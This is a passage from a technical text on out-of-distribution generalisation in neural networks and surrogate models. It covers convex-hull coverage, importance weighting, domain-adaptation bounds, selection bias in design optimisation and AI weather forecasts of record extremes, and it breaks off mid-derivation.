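The evidence covers eight datasets and three loss functions. For each new test set, the researchers trained a small separate classifier to tell it apart from the training data, and measured unfamiliarity by how well the classifier succeeded. The more unfamiliar the test set, the closer the predictions came to the best constant guess. The researchers think this happens because trained layers respond mainly to the few patterns that training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases (the fixed numbers that each layer adds), and their combined effect was close to the best constant guess.

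However, images altered on purpose to fool a classifier produced stronger signals than ordinary ones and moved its predictions away from the constant. The predictions of a model that estimates age from photographs drifted to the constant when the images were blurred, but speckled noise raised them. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about straight-line growth to regression networks without normalisation and with unlimited outputs. Normalisation can't fully explain why the signal shrinks instead, because Kang and colleagues also saw it shrink in networks without normalisation. Ziomek and colleagues point to the number of inputs. Two random images have little in common when each consists of thousands of numbers, so the conditions under which predictions grow without limit rarely arise.

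The inputs are also unfamiliar in different ways. A rotated digit or a sketch of a dog has pixel values in the usual range but in an unusual arrangement. Xu and colleagues instead made the inputs larger. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so the signal does not fade as the input grows. An energy surrogate with a dozen inputs and ReLU units is much closer to this second case. As wall insulation improves beyond the range of the data, an engineer should expect the surrogate's predictions to follow a straight line rather than return to the average.

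Large pretrained models for tables, such as prior-fitted networks, train on millions of synthetic datasets and then take a new training set as part of their input. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained one of these networks on data from step functions. When they gave it data that such functions rarely produce, its predictions came to resemble those of a nearest-neighbour model. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) warns that these networks can fail without warning, because the examples and queries in pretraining always come from the same source.

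### Whether stated confidence falls

A classifier turns a score $s_k$ for each class into a probability, usually $e^{s_k}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. In a ReLU network, the scores eventually change linearly along any direction from the origin. Suppose two classes differ in score by $0.5t$ at distance $t$. The leading class then has a probability of 73% at $t=2$ and 99.995% at $t=20$, although the second input is much further from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that confidence grows this way in almost all cases.

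The result applies to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes, so image classifiers cannot reach arbitrarily high confidence in this way. The drift to a constant often lowers their confidence, because the constant reflects the class shares in the training data and usually no single class dominates. One remedy for unbounded inputs, from *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), is to add an extra class whose probability outweighs those of all the original classes far from the training data.

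Regression networks trained with squared loss output a single number with no measure of confidence. Kang and colleagues found that when these networks also predict a standard deviation, it tends to rise on unfamiliar inputs. They also made use of the drift in a task where a model earned 1 point for a correct label, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for any fixed label is −3.5, so a model trained to predict rewards drifts towards abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data.

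Another common approach is to train several networks and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. This can work where networks trained on the same data still make different predictions. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small ReLU networks on only the inputs 0 and 1, and the predictions between those inputs varied widely with the random starting weights. Beyond the edge of dense data, though, ReLU networks tend to continue the same slope. Rocha and colleagues tested an ensemble on an inverse-square function at distances outside the training range, and the disagreement among its members was only 9% of their error. Similarly, networks trained on dense data for $x^2$ from 0 to 3 would all predict about 27 at $x = 6$, where the true value is 36.

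## How much data it takes to cover many inputs

It is easy to see that 6 lies outside training data that run from 0 to 3, but when a model has a dozen inputs instead of one, it is much harder to tell whether the data cover a new case. The simplest check compares each input with its lowest and highest values in the training data. This would catch a wall with a U-value of 0.10 when the data stop at 0.15, but it misses out-of-combination cases, where each input is within its range but the data don't cover the combination.

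### Box, hull and density

In the earlier example of a city, newer offices have both better walls and better windows. Suppose the wall U-values run from 0.15 to 0.25, and the window U-values rise linearly with them from 0.7 to 1.0, give or take 0.03. On a plot of window U-value against wall U-value, the buildings form a narrow diagonal band.

The two ranges define a rectangle, called the bounding box, and the band fills only a sixth of it. An old building with newly insulated walls (0.15) and its original windows (1.0) lies in an empty corner of the box, because every building in the data with walls that well insulated has windows between 0.67 and 0.73.

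The convex hull leaves this corner out. It is the smallest convex region that contains all the training points, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. A point $x$ lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of training points $x_i$:

$$x=\sum_i\lambda_i x_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i\lambda_i=1$$

The hull can contain large gaps. If the city built no offices for twenty years, the data might include walls near 0.15 and near 0.25 but none in between. A building at 0.20 and 0.85 would then be in the middle of the hull but far from every example. Density, the number of training points close to the new case, would reveal the gap. It is also a better guide at the edge of the data, where a wall at 0.149 is outside both the box and the hull but has many close neighbours. But using density requires someone to decide how near a point must be to count as close, and how to compare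 a difference in U-value with a difference in floor area.

### Removing blocks from the training data

In *A surrogate model for topology optimisation of elastic structures via parametric autoencoders*, Giacomini and Huerta (2025) tested the effect of such gaps on a surrogate with only two inputs. Topology optimisation finds where to put a limited amount of material to make a structure as stiff as possible. Their structure fills part of a rectangle with a fixed left side, and the inputs are the position and angle of a force on the other three sides. They computed the best layout for every combination of 45 positions and 60 angles, 2,700 in all, and trained a network to predict each layout as a picture of 12,800 cells.

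They first held out a random tenth of the layouts for testing. They then held out whole blocks of positions or angles and tested on those. The table gives the squared error as a share of the squared true values. It also shows the error of an autoencoder, a network that receives the true layout, compresses it to at most 25 numbers and reconstructs it.

| Layouts missing from training | Surrogate | Autoencoder |
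|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 12% | 6% |
| Two gaps closely surrounded by training cases | 13% each | 7% and 5% |
| All angles, for forces on the middle of the right side | 29% | 31% |
| All angles, for forces at the left end of the bottom | 36% | 38% |
| Three large regions | 42% to 60% | 26% to 36% |

The gap in the middle of the right side lies inside the convex hull, because the training data include positions on both sides of it. Even so, the error there was more than twice that of the random split, and not much below the error for the gap at the left end, which lies outside the hull. The comparison between the two gaps is rough because they may differ in size. The random split did not reveal these larger errors because nearly every test layout had close neighbours in the training set.

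The autoencoder helps explain the errors. It did badly on the large regions even though its input was the correct answer, so the layouts there must have looked unlike those in training. Another split removed some angles at every position. On that split, the autoencoder's error was only 10% and the surrogate's was 28%, because the layouts had familiar shapes but the surrogate had not learned which layout went with which force.

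Giacomini and Huerta pass the predictions to an optimiser that solves the equations of elasticity, rather than using them as finished designs. Even for forces from the missing blocks, the resulting structure's flexibility under load was within 4% of the reference value, and the optimiser needed about half the usual number of steps.

### The cost of more inputs

With two inputs, 2,700 simulations were enough to cover the whole domain in steps of three degrees. Coverage this dense soon becomes impossible as inputs are added, and new designs become less likely to fall even within the bounding box of the training data. Suppose each input of a new design has a 95% chance of falling within its training range, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, for 10 inputs and 36% for 20. Correlated inputs tend to go out of range together, so the actual chances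 are usually higher.

The box also becomes emptier as inputs are added. If $n$ points are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, there is on average one point per smaller cube with sides of length $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For 1,000 points, this length is 0.03 with two inputs and 0.56 with twelve, which is more than half the range of every input. Halving the length takes four times as many points with two inputs and 4,096 times as many with twelve. This is one form of the curse of dimensionality.

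The energy surrogate's 1,000 simulated boxes are very sparse. If we call each of twelve inputs either low or high, there are 4,096 combinations, so at least three quarters of them have no example.

Aguilar and colleagues measured how many training points a network needs when coverage is the only obstacle. The inputs were $d$ angles, and the target was the product of their sines, scaled to have the same variance for every $d$. The network received the sine and cosine of each angle, which is the right feature map for this target. The test angles were a full turn beyond the training angles, so their sines and cosines fell in the same region as those in training. The table shows the test R² for each number of training points.

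| Number of inputs | $3^d$ points | $4^d$ points | $5^d$ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.78 (81 points) | 0.66 (256) | 0.99 (625) |
| 6 | −0.79 (729) | 0.70 (4,096) | 0.99 (15,625) |
| 8 | −0.67 (6,561) | 0.86 (65,536) | not run |

With $3^d$ points for $d$ inputs, the network did worse than a constant prediction. The researchers put the critical number at about $4^d$, but accurate predictions took $5^d$. For twelve inputs, $4^d$ is about 17 million points.

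In every case, R² on held-out points was almost the same with or without the extra turn. A standard test would therefore have revealed the lack of data here, though it can't reveal a wrong feature map.

This target is unusually demanding because all its inputs interact. The product averages to zero over any one angle, whatever the values of the other angles. The researchers also tried sums of products that each involve only some of the angles. With six inputs and 4,096 points, the R² was at least 0.98 when each product had up to five angles, and fell to 0.70 only when it had all six.

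They did not try those targets with fewer than $4^d$ points, but another of their experiments suggests that far fewer can be enough. It used only $2^{12}$ (4,096) points for twelve angles. The target was the average of the angles' sines plus a small multiple of their product. The network's typical error was 0.008, while the target's standard deviation was about 0.13. The network could have come that close without learning the product, which typically contributes only about 0.005.

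Energy demand is probably closer to this second kind of target. The formula for heat loss through a wall multiplies only three quantities, and the losses through walls, roof and windows are added together, so most interactions involve only a few inputs. If we divide each of three independent inputs into four ranges, we get 64 combinations, and 1,000 random boxes give about 16 examples of each. This may be why a surrogate with a dozen inputs can work with so few simulations. We can test whether it does on held-out boxes, provided that the new designs resemble the boxes.

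### The dispute over the convex hull

In a high-dimensional cube, nearly all the volume is close to the surface. With twelve inputs, 72% of the volume lies where at least one input is in the top or bottom 5% of its range. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concludes that a model of such data must predict outside the convex hull of its training examples even when the new cases come from the same distribution.

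Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) built a larger argument around this in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They define interpolation as prediction inside the hull and extrapolation as prediction outside it, and cite a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to 1 if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if it is below. For 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

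Real images gave a similar result. The researchers took small patches from three image collections and counted how many test patches lay in the hull of the training patches. The share fell exponentially as the patches grew, and was negligible long before they reached full size. The researchers then replaced the pixels with 512 numbers per image, computed by a trained network. On ImageNet, with a million training images, 90% of the test images were in the hull when the researchers used 10 of these numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

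They concluded that current models are extrapolating. They argued that an input lying outside the hull is not a sign that the prediction will be poor, since many of these models are very accurate.

Photographs of one chair might differ only in camera angle, distance and lighting, so they would lie on a surface with few dimensions inside the much larger space of pixels. Balestriero and colleagues showed with artificial data that if such a surface is flat, the number of points needed depends only on its dimension. A curved surface can require far more, because even a single line that bends through many dimensions has a hull with all of those dimensions, and filling that hull takes exponentially many points.

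Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts this calculation but not the conclusion. A circle shows why. If the training points are at 0° and 90°, their hull is the straight line that joins them. A new point at 45° lies outside that hull, although it is between the training points along the circle. The same is true of every new point on a circle, which always lies outside the hull of the earlier ones. By the hull definition, the network that learned the sine from the pair $(\sin x,\cos x)$ was extrapolating at every new point, yet it was accurate because each one had close neighbours along the circle.

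Bonnasse-Gahot looked for such a surface in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. The last hidden layer had 128 units. An autoencoder compressed the activity of these units to between 2 and 16 numbers, then reconstructed it. The rest of the network classified the image from the reconstruction. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the original accuracy, and better networks needed fewer. In this compressed space, most test images were inside the hull of the training images.

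Compression can also create this result artificially. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight common methods for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but the plots made it look as if many did. The classification test partly answers this concern by showing that the compressed numbers kept what the network needed to recognise the images, but they may still have lost the information that would distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

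Bonnasse-Gahot found no clear relation between the share of test images in the hull and the accuracy of the network. Closeness to training images was a better guide, as the networks were more often right about test images that had close neighbours. Both sides therefore agree that the hull is a poor guide to accuracy on images, and much of their remaining disagreement is about the meaning of "extrapolation". If it means prediction outside the support of the training distribution, then prediction on a new photograph from the same source is interpolation, even though the photograph lies outside the hull of the earlier ones. Wu and colleagues note that this definition and the one based on the hull are not fully compatible.

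The accuracy of image classifiers outside the hull therefore doesn't justify trusting an energy surrogate on a wall at 0.10. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, and *Over-parameterization* (2022), which also found every test image outside the hull, describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited". But the wall is half the width of the training range beyond the data, in an input that directly affects the answer. When there are only a few inputs, the hull is still a practical way to find corners of the input range that have no training data.

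### How a linear target reduces the need for data

The exponential growth applies to functions that can vary freely in every region. For a linear function, a few examples in the right places can be enough. Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues gives a condition under which a ReLU network learns a linear target $g(x)=\beta^\top x$. The network has two layers and trains in the idealised NTK regime, as in their Theorem 1. The support of the training distribution must contain a connected region that has points in every direction from the origin, meaning that for every nonzero $w$ there is some $k>0$ such that $kw$ lies in the region. As the number of examples grows, the network's prediction then converges to $\beta^\top x$ at every $x$, including points far from the data.

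A companion result shows that the network learns the function exactly if the training set contains $d$ perpendicular vectors and their negatives. For twelve inputs, that is 24 points, compared with 17 million for the product of sines.

Ordinary linear regression needs only half as many, because it can represent only linear functions. A ReLU network can also represent functions that bend, such as $|x|$, so it needs examples on both sides of the origin. Positive inputs alone would fit $x$ and $|x|$ equally well. Areas and U-values are always positive, but practitioners often subtract the average from every input and from the output, which moves the origin to the middle of the data. This also removes any constant term from a linear target, as the theorem requires.

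Xu and colleagues tested the condition on finite networks with many settings. Errors were small when the training data covered all directions, but much larger when one input was constant or some inputs were restricted to one sign. The intermediate roof area is a constant input because it is zero in every simulated box.

When inputs are correlated, the data can also leave out some directions of variation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts, and suggest that this is one reason models that rely on such coincidences fail elsewhere. The same happens with the city's offices if wall and window U-values lie exactly on the diagonal line. Suppose demand is linear in the two U-values, and the buildings with the best walls and windows need 12 MWh a year less than those with the worst. The walls could account for the whole saving, or the windows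 could, and both explanations would fit the data perfectly.

With the scatter of 0.03 around the line, the two explanations' predictions differ by up to 1.2 MWh for buildings in the data, so enough precise measurements could distinguish the explanations, as the theorem implies. For the old building with new walls and its original windows, the predictions differ by the full 12 MWh.

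## When the application follows a different distribution

A model may do worse in use than its test error suggested even when all the inputs are familiar, because some of them are much more common in the application than in the training data. In an earlier example, five-storey buildings made up 2% of the training distribution and 20% of the architect's work. The average error on held-out boxes therefore gives those buildings a tenth of the weight they have in the architect's work. If this is purely a covariate shift, reweighting the training examples can correct the imbalance.

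### Importance weighting

Write $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{use}}$ for the densities of the inputs in training and in use, and $L(x)$ for the model's expected loss at the input $x$. The expected loss in use is

$$\int L(x)\,p_{\text{use}}(x)\,dx=\int L(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{train}}\big[w(x)\,L(x)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

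The middle step multiplies and divides by $p_{\text{train}}$. The result is an average over the training distribution, so we can estimate it from the training examples. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by $w(x_i)$, and training minimises the average of these weighted losses. A five-storey box gets a weight of 10, and every other box gets 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. Estimating the weights requires a sample of inputs from the application, but not their outputs.

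Weighting helps most when the model cannot fit the true relation everywhere. The best straight line for $x^2$ on inputs spread evenly from 0 to 3 is $3x-1.5$. If the application only produces inputs spread evenly between 2 and 3, the weights are 3 there and 0 elsewhere, and the best line becomes $5x-6.17$. Between 2 and 3, this line is off by at most 0.17, while the unweighted line is off by up to 1.5. A quadratic model would gain nothing from weighting, since it already fits the whole curve.

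The weighted line uses only a third of the data. The effective sample size expresses this loss for any set of weights:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

$n_{\text{eff}}$ is $n$ when all the weights are equal and close to 1 when one example carries almost all the weight. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) proves that $n_{\text{eff}}/n$ approaches $1/\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]$ for large samples. For the five-storey example this limit is 0.38, so 1,000 weighted boxes carry about as much information as 377 boxes drawn from the application's distribution.

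Now suppose that a single input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, and one with mean $\mu$ and the same standard deviation in use. Dividing the two densities gives $w(x)=e^{\mu x-\mu^2/2}$. Since the average of $e^{2\mu x}$ over the training distribution is $e^{2\mu^2}$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]=e^{-\mu^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[e^{2\mu x}\big]=e^{\mu^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,e^{-\mu^2}$$

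Of 1,000 examples, a shift of one standard deviation leaves 368 (37%), and a shift of two leaves 18 (1.8%). At three standard deviations the formula gives less than one example, even though the two distributions formally overlap everywhere. Half of the application's inputs then lie above 3, where there are only one or two of the 1,000 training examples. The figure computed from actual weights can be misleading here, because it never falls below 1 and can be high simply because the sample has no points in the region that matters.

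More inputs make this worse. If $d$ independent inputs each shift by $\mu$ standard deviations, the share is $e^{-d\mu^2}$, so a shift of half a standard deviation in each of twelve inputs reduces it to 5%. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding an input cannot raise the limiting share, and they recommend reducing the number of inputs before weighting.

A wider spread in use can do more damage than a shifted mean. If both distributions have mean 0 but the standard deviation in use is more than 1.41 times that in training, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]$ is infinite. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that the guarantees for importance weighting require this quantity to be finite, but in practice it often isn't, and a single training point can then dominate the fit. The weights are also uncertain. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation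 and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing theory assumes that the ratio is bounded or known exactly.

The method fails for application cases where $p_{\text{train}}$ is zero, because the ratio is undefined and there are no training examples to weight. Suppose 30% of the architect's designs have walls with a U-value below 0.15, and none of the training boxes do. The correct weights for the boxes then average 0.7 instead of 1, and the weighted loss leaves out those designs. Rescaling the weights to average 1, which is common practice, hides the gap. *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2023) weights the application's cases as well as the training examples. This increases the effective sample size, but it can't supply the missing outputs for designs outside the training data.

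### Concept shift and shortcuts

The derivation above uses the same $L(x)$ for training and use, so it assumes that an input leads to the same outputs in both. Under concept shift this assumption is false, and no choice of weights can fix this, because weights change how much each example counts but not its output. In the earlier case of floor area measured by two different rules, every training example pairs the old measurement with a demand, whatever its weight. Correcting the model requires new examples or knowledge of what changed, such as the rule for converting one measurement into the other.

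A shortcut is an input that predicts the output in training only because it is correlated with something else that affects the output. Suppose a city's records list each building's heating system but not its insulation, and a model uses them to predict how much heat the rooms need. Well-insulated buildings need 30 MWh a year and poorly insulated ones need 60. In the records, 90% of the buildings with heat pumps are well insulated, so the model learns to predict 33 MWh for a building with a heat pump. Then the city subsidises heat pumps in old buildings, and the share of heat-pump buildings that are well insulated drops to 30%. Their average need is now 51 MWh, although neither the physics nor the definition of a heat pump has changed.

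Testing on held-out records from before the subsidy would not have revealed the shortcut, because the shortcut works on those records too. A model that doesn't use the heating system as an input would even have scored worse on that test.

If the records had included insulation, this would have been a covariate shift, because the need for heat given both inputs would stay the same and only the frequency of their combinations would change. Weighting could then correct the model, with a weight of 7 for poorly insulated buildings among those with heat pumps. The same change can therefore be a covariate shift for one model and a concept shift for another, depending on their inputs. Removing inputs to improve the effective sample size is risky for the same reason. If a removed input affects the output, the relation between the remaining inputs and the output may no longer be stable.

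### A bound on the error in use

Most applications involve some mixture of these shifts. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on the resulting error for classifiers with two possible labels. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h)$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{use}}(h)$ be the shares of cases that the classifier $h$ labels wrongly under each distribution, and let $\mathcal H$ be the set of classifiers that training can choose from. Apart from a correction for finite samples, every $h$ in $\mathcal H$ satisfies

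$$\varepsilon_{\text{use}}(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h)+\tfrac12\,d+\lambda$$

Two classifiers in $\mathcal H$ disagree on some fraction of inputs, and that fraction can differ between training and use. The divergence $d$ is twice the largest such difference over all pairs in $\mathcal H$. The joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest sum that any single classifier in $\mathcal H$ can reach when its error rates in training and in use are added.

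To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that reaches $\lambda$. In use, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree in use at most $\tfrac12 d$ more often than in training, and in training they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. With a training error of 2%, a half-divergence of 5% and a joint error of 3%, the error in use is at most 10%.

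Labelled training data give the first term. One can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell the two distributions apart. But the joint error also depends on the correct labels for inputs from the application, which are missing. Ben-David and colleagues expect this error to be small where adaptation makes sense. If it is large, no classifier in $\mathcal H$ does well on both distributions, and there is little hope of using the training data to find one that does well in the application.

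When the joint error is unknown, a low training error and a small divergence do not guarantee a low error in the application. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with an example that can be pictured as a street of 200 houses. Odd-numbered houses are unrenovated and even-numbered houses are renovated. The classifiers in $\mathcal H$ see only the house number, and each predicts "renovated" below some number and "unrenovated" from there on. The model is trained on the odd side and applied to the even side. The best classifier on the odd side predicts "unrenovated" for every house, so it makes no errors there but is always wrong on the even side. The half-divergence is only 1%, because any stretch of the street contains almost equally many odd and even houses. The relation of output to input is also the same on both sides, because the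 house number determines the correct label. The failure is due entirely to the joint error, which is 100%.

No number in this street occurs on both sides, but the result would still hold if every house had a tiny probability in both distributions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that without labels from the application, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed if we assume only covariate shift and a small divergence, or only covariate shift and a small joint error. They also construct pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, such that reweighting greatly improves the classifier in one task and ruins it in the other.

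These are worst cases, and real labels seldom alternate from one house to the next. The cases still show why a few labelled examples from the application are so useful, since those examples directly measure the model's error in use. Such examples can also improve the model. *A theory of learning from different domains* studies training that minimises a weighted sum of the errors on a large old dataset and a small new one. In a test on sentiment classification, a suitable weighting did better than using either dataset alone or weighting every example equally.

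*Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar bound for car aerodynamics. It has one term for differences in shape and another for differences in the simulated physics, which comparing shapes cannot reveal.

### Tumour detection at an unseen hospital

Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes from five hospitals, and the task is to tell whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour. The hospitals use different staining protocols, so the colours vary. Aguilar and colleagues trained an image classifier on 60,000 patches from three of the hospitals, then tested it on other patches from the same three and on patches from a hospital that was not in the training data.

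They measured performance by AUC, the area under the curve that plots detected tumours against false alarms. It equals the probability that a random tumour patch gets a higher score than a random normal patch, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two tumour patches score 0.9 and 0.4 and two normal ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the tumour patch has the higher score in three of the four tumour-normal pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

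| Treatment of the images | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.754 |
| Stain normalisation | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| Each image's colour channels set to the same mean and spread | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| Random colour changes during training | 0.995 | 0.969 |
| One fixed colour change for all images | 0.998 | 0.631 |

Without treatment, the share of correct labels fell from 98.5% to 68.2%. Moving the threshold between "tumour" and "normal" would not have solved the problem, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The five training runs scored almost the same on the training hospitals but varied widely on the unseen one.

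Stain normalisation uses a physical model of how dyes absorb light. It estimates how much of each dye a patch contains, then redraws the patch with the dye colours of one reference patch from the training data.

The failure could have been one of range or of meaning, but the colours had certainly left the training range. The unseen hospital's average patch lay 3.0 standard deviations from the centre of the training colours, and only 29% of its patches fell inside the region that holds 95% of the training patches. Normalisation reduced the distance to 0.4 standard deviations and raised the share to 95%. Importance weighting would have helped little with such a large shift. If the colours were normally distributed with equal spread, the formula above would give an effective sample of about 7 patches out of 60,000.

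But the colours shifted because the same tissue gives different pixel values when it is stained differently. A given shade of purple no longer stood for the same amount of dye, just as "floor area" no longer stood for the same measurement. The relation between tissue and diagnosis can't have changed much, or correcting the colours would not have restored the AUC. The failure therefore looks like a change in what the inputs meant. Unlike the change in floor area, it was large enough to push the inputs out of range, so a range check could have caught it.

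The other treatments support this interpretation. Applying the same colour change to every image preserves the differences between hospitals, and it did not help. Standardising each image separately, which removes most of those differences, worked as well as stain normalisation, even though it does not model the dyes. All of these results come from one unseen hospital, so small differences between the successful treatments mean little.

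### Shift caused by searching for the best design

Users can also cause a shift themselves by using the model to choose among options. Suppose an architect uses the energy surrogate to pick the variant with the lowest predicted energy use from 1,000 that all actually need 50 MWh a year. If the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 MWh, the lowest prediction will average about 46.8 MWh. The surrogate is unbiased over all the variants, but it underestimates the chosen variant's energy use by about 3.2 MWh on average.

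Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this excess the selection tax. They prove that with $N$ candidates and errors of typical size $\sigma$, it is at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$ on average, and that it can grow at that rate when the errors are normally distributed. The tax is smaller when the candidates' true quality varies much more than the errors do, because the choice then depends mostly on true quality.

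They also prove that a surrogate can have an R² arbitrarily close to 1 and still lead to the choice of the worst design. For instance, suppose the true demands of 1,000 variants run evenly from 40 to 60 MWh, and the surrogate predicts all of them perfectly except the worst, for which it predicts 39 MWh. Its R² is 0.987, but an architect searching for the lowest predicted demand picks the building that needs 60 MWh. A test on 50 random variants would miss the error 95% of the time.

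In most real searches the inputs shift as well. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) describes how an optimiser tends to select designs that are rare or absent in the training data, because the prediction error there happens to be favourable. The best designs are also often unlike past ones. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) calls this the central difficulty of optimising from a fixed dataset, since the data may barely cover the region where those designs lie.

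A search can go wrong even if it never leaves the training range. *EngiBench* (Felten, Apaza and colleagues, 2025) fitted surrogates to simulations of a power converter, a circuit that changes one voltage into another. The ten inputs were six capacitances, three inductances and the fraction of time the switches are on. The surrogates predicted the ratio of output to input voltage, which should be 0.25, and the ripple, the unwanted fluctuation of the output voltage. Of the 13,824 simulated circuits in the dataset, a third combined the extreme values of all capacitances and inductances, and the rest were spread between those extremes.

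The researchers tuned the networks carefully and averaged seven of them for each output. A genetic algorithm then searched the same ranges for circuits that could not improve on one of the two goals without getting worse on the other. When the researchers simulated these circuits, the results differed systematically from the networks' predictions in all ten runs, each with a p-value of 0.001, the lowest their statistical test could produce.

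Felten and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the ripple. Diodes and switches make it jump at certain thresholds, and the data contain few circuits with very large ripple. Averaging several networks reduced the random differences between them but not their shared errors. The test shows that predictions and simulations disagreed, but it does not separate the effect of the search from the general difficulty of predicting ripple.

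One remedy is to keep the search close to the training data. The glider study measured each candidate's distance to its 20 nearest training designs and rejected candidates whose distance exceeded a fixed limit. Other methods penalise optimistic predictions for unfamiliar designs. *Autofocused oracles for model-based design* (2020) treats the search as a covariate shift and retrains the model with new importance weights as the search moves. It recommends search methods that move in limited steps, because this keeps the weights from varying too much.

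Testing can also imitate the search. Ma and Zhao recommend drawing many sets of candidates, using the surrogate to pick a winner from each, and running the true simulation or experiment only on the winners. Across 432 fitted surrogates, the results of such a test had a rank correlation of at least 0.80 with the surrogate's later performance in a search, while the correlation for R² was as low as 0.33 in some settings.

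Their stricter rule is that a surrogate may be used to propose designs, but every final conclusion must be based on true evaluations. The surrogate's errors can then waste simulations, but they can't make a bad design pass as a good one. The rule still saves many true evaluations when the aim is to find designs above a set standard. In their experiments, it cut the number by a factor of 14 for a campaign of 100 designs, including the evaluations used to train and test the surrogate.

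## Weather forecasts beyond the historical record

Weather forecasting tests the range condition on a large scale. Every year, some places have hotter, colder or windier weather than any in their records, and within days forecasters learn whether their models predicted it. They can also compare data-driven models with physics-based ones, whose equations for the motion of air apply equally well to record-breaking weather.

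AI weather models learn from past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines observations with a physics-based model. A neural network receives the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six or twelve hours later. Repeating this step gives a forecast for several days ahead.

### Record-breaking weather in 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Their paper, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026.

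The study divided the world's land, excluding Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, the record was the most extreme value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the training period of nearly all the AI models. Values in 2020 broke these records in 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. A case is one cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce thousands.

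Across all weather in 2020, the AI models predicted wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times (the time between forecast and event), and all but Pangu-Weather predicted temperature better at most of them. But for record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme the heat, cold and wind would be. Their errors two days ahead grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, while HRES's error on temperature records hardly changed with the margin. The results for 2018 were similar.

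Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models cannot extrapolate properly and behave as if they had a soft limit near the most extreme local value in training. Such a limit would resemble the constant prediction of a decision tree more than the straight line of a ReLU network. The test favoured GraphCast in one respect, because its forecasts for 2020 came from a version trained on data through 2019, so some of the records may not have been new to it.

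### The effect of selecting extreme outcomes

A forecast can fall further and further short of extreme outcomes without having any limit. Suppose a day's temperature anomaly, its difference from normal, is the sum of a predictable part $P$ and a chaotic part $C$ that nobody can know in advance. The two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best possible forecast of the mean is then $P$. On days when the outcome turns out to be $y$, this forecast averages

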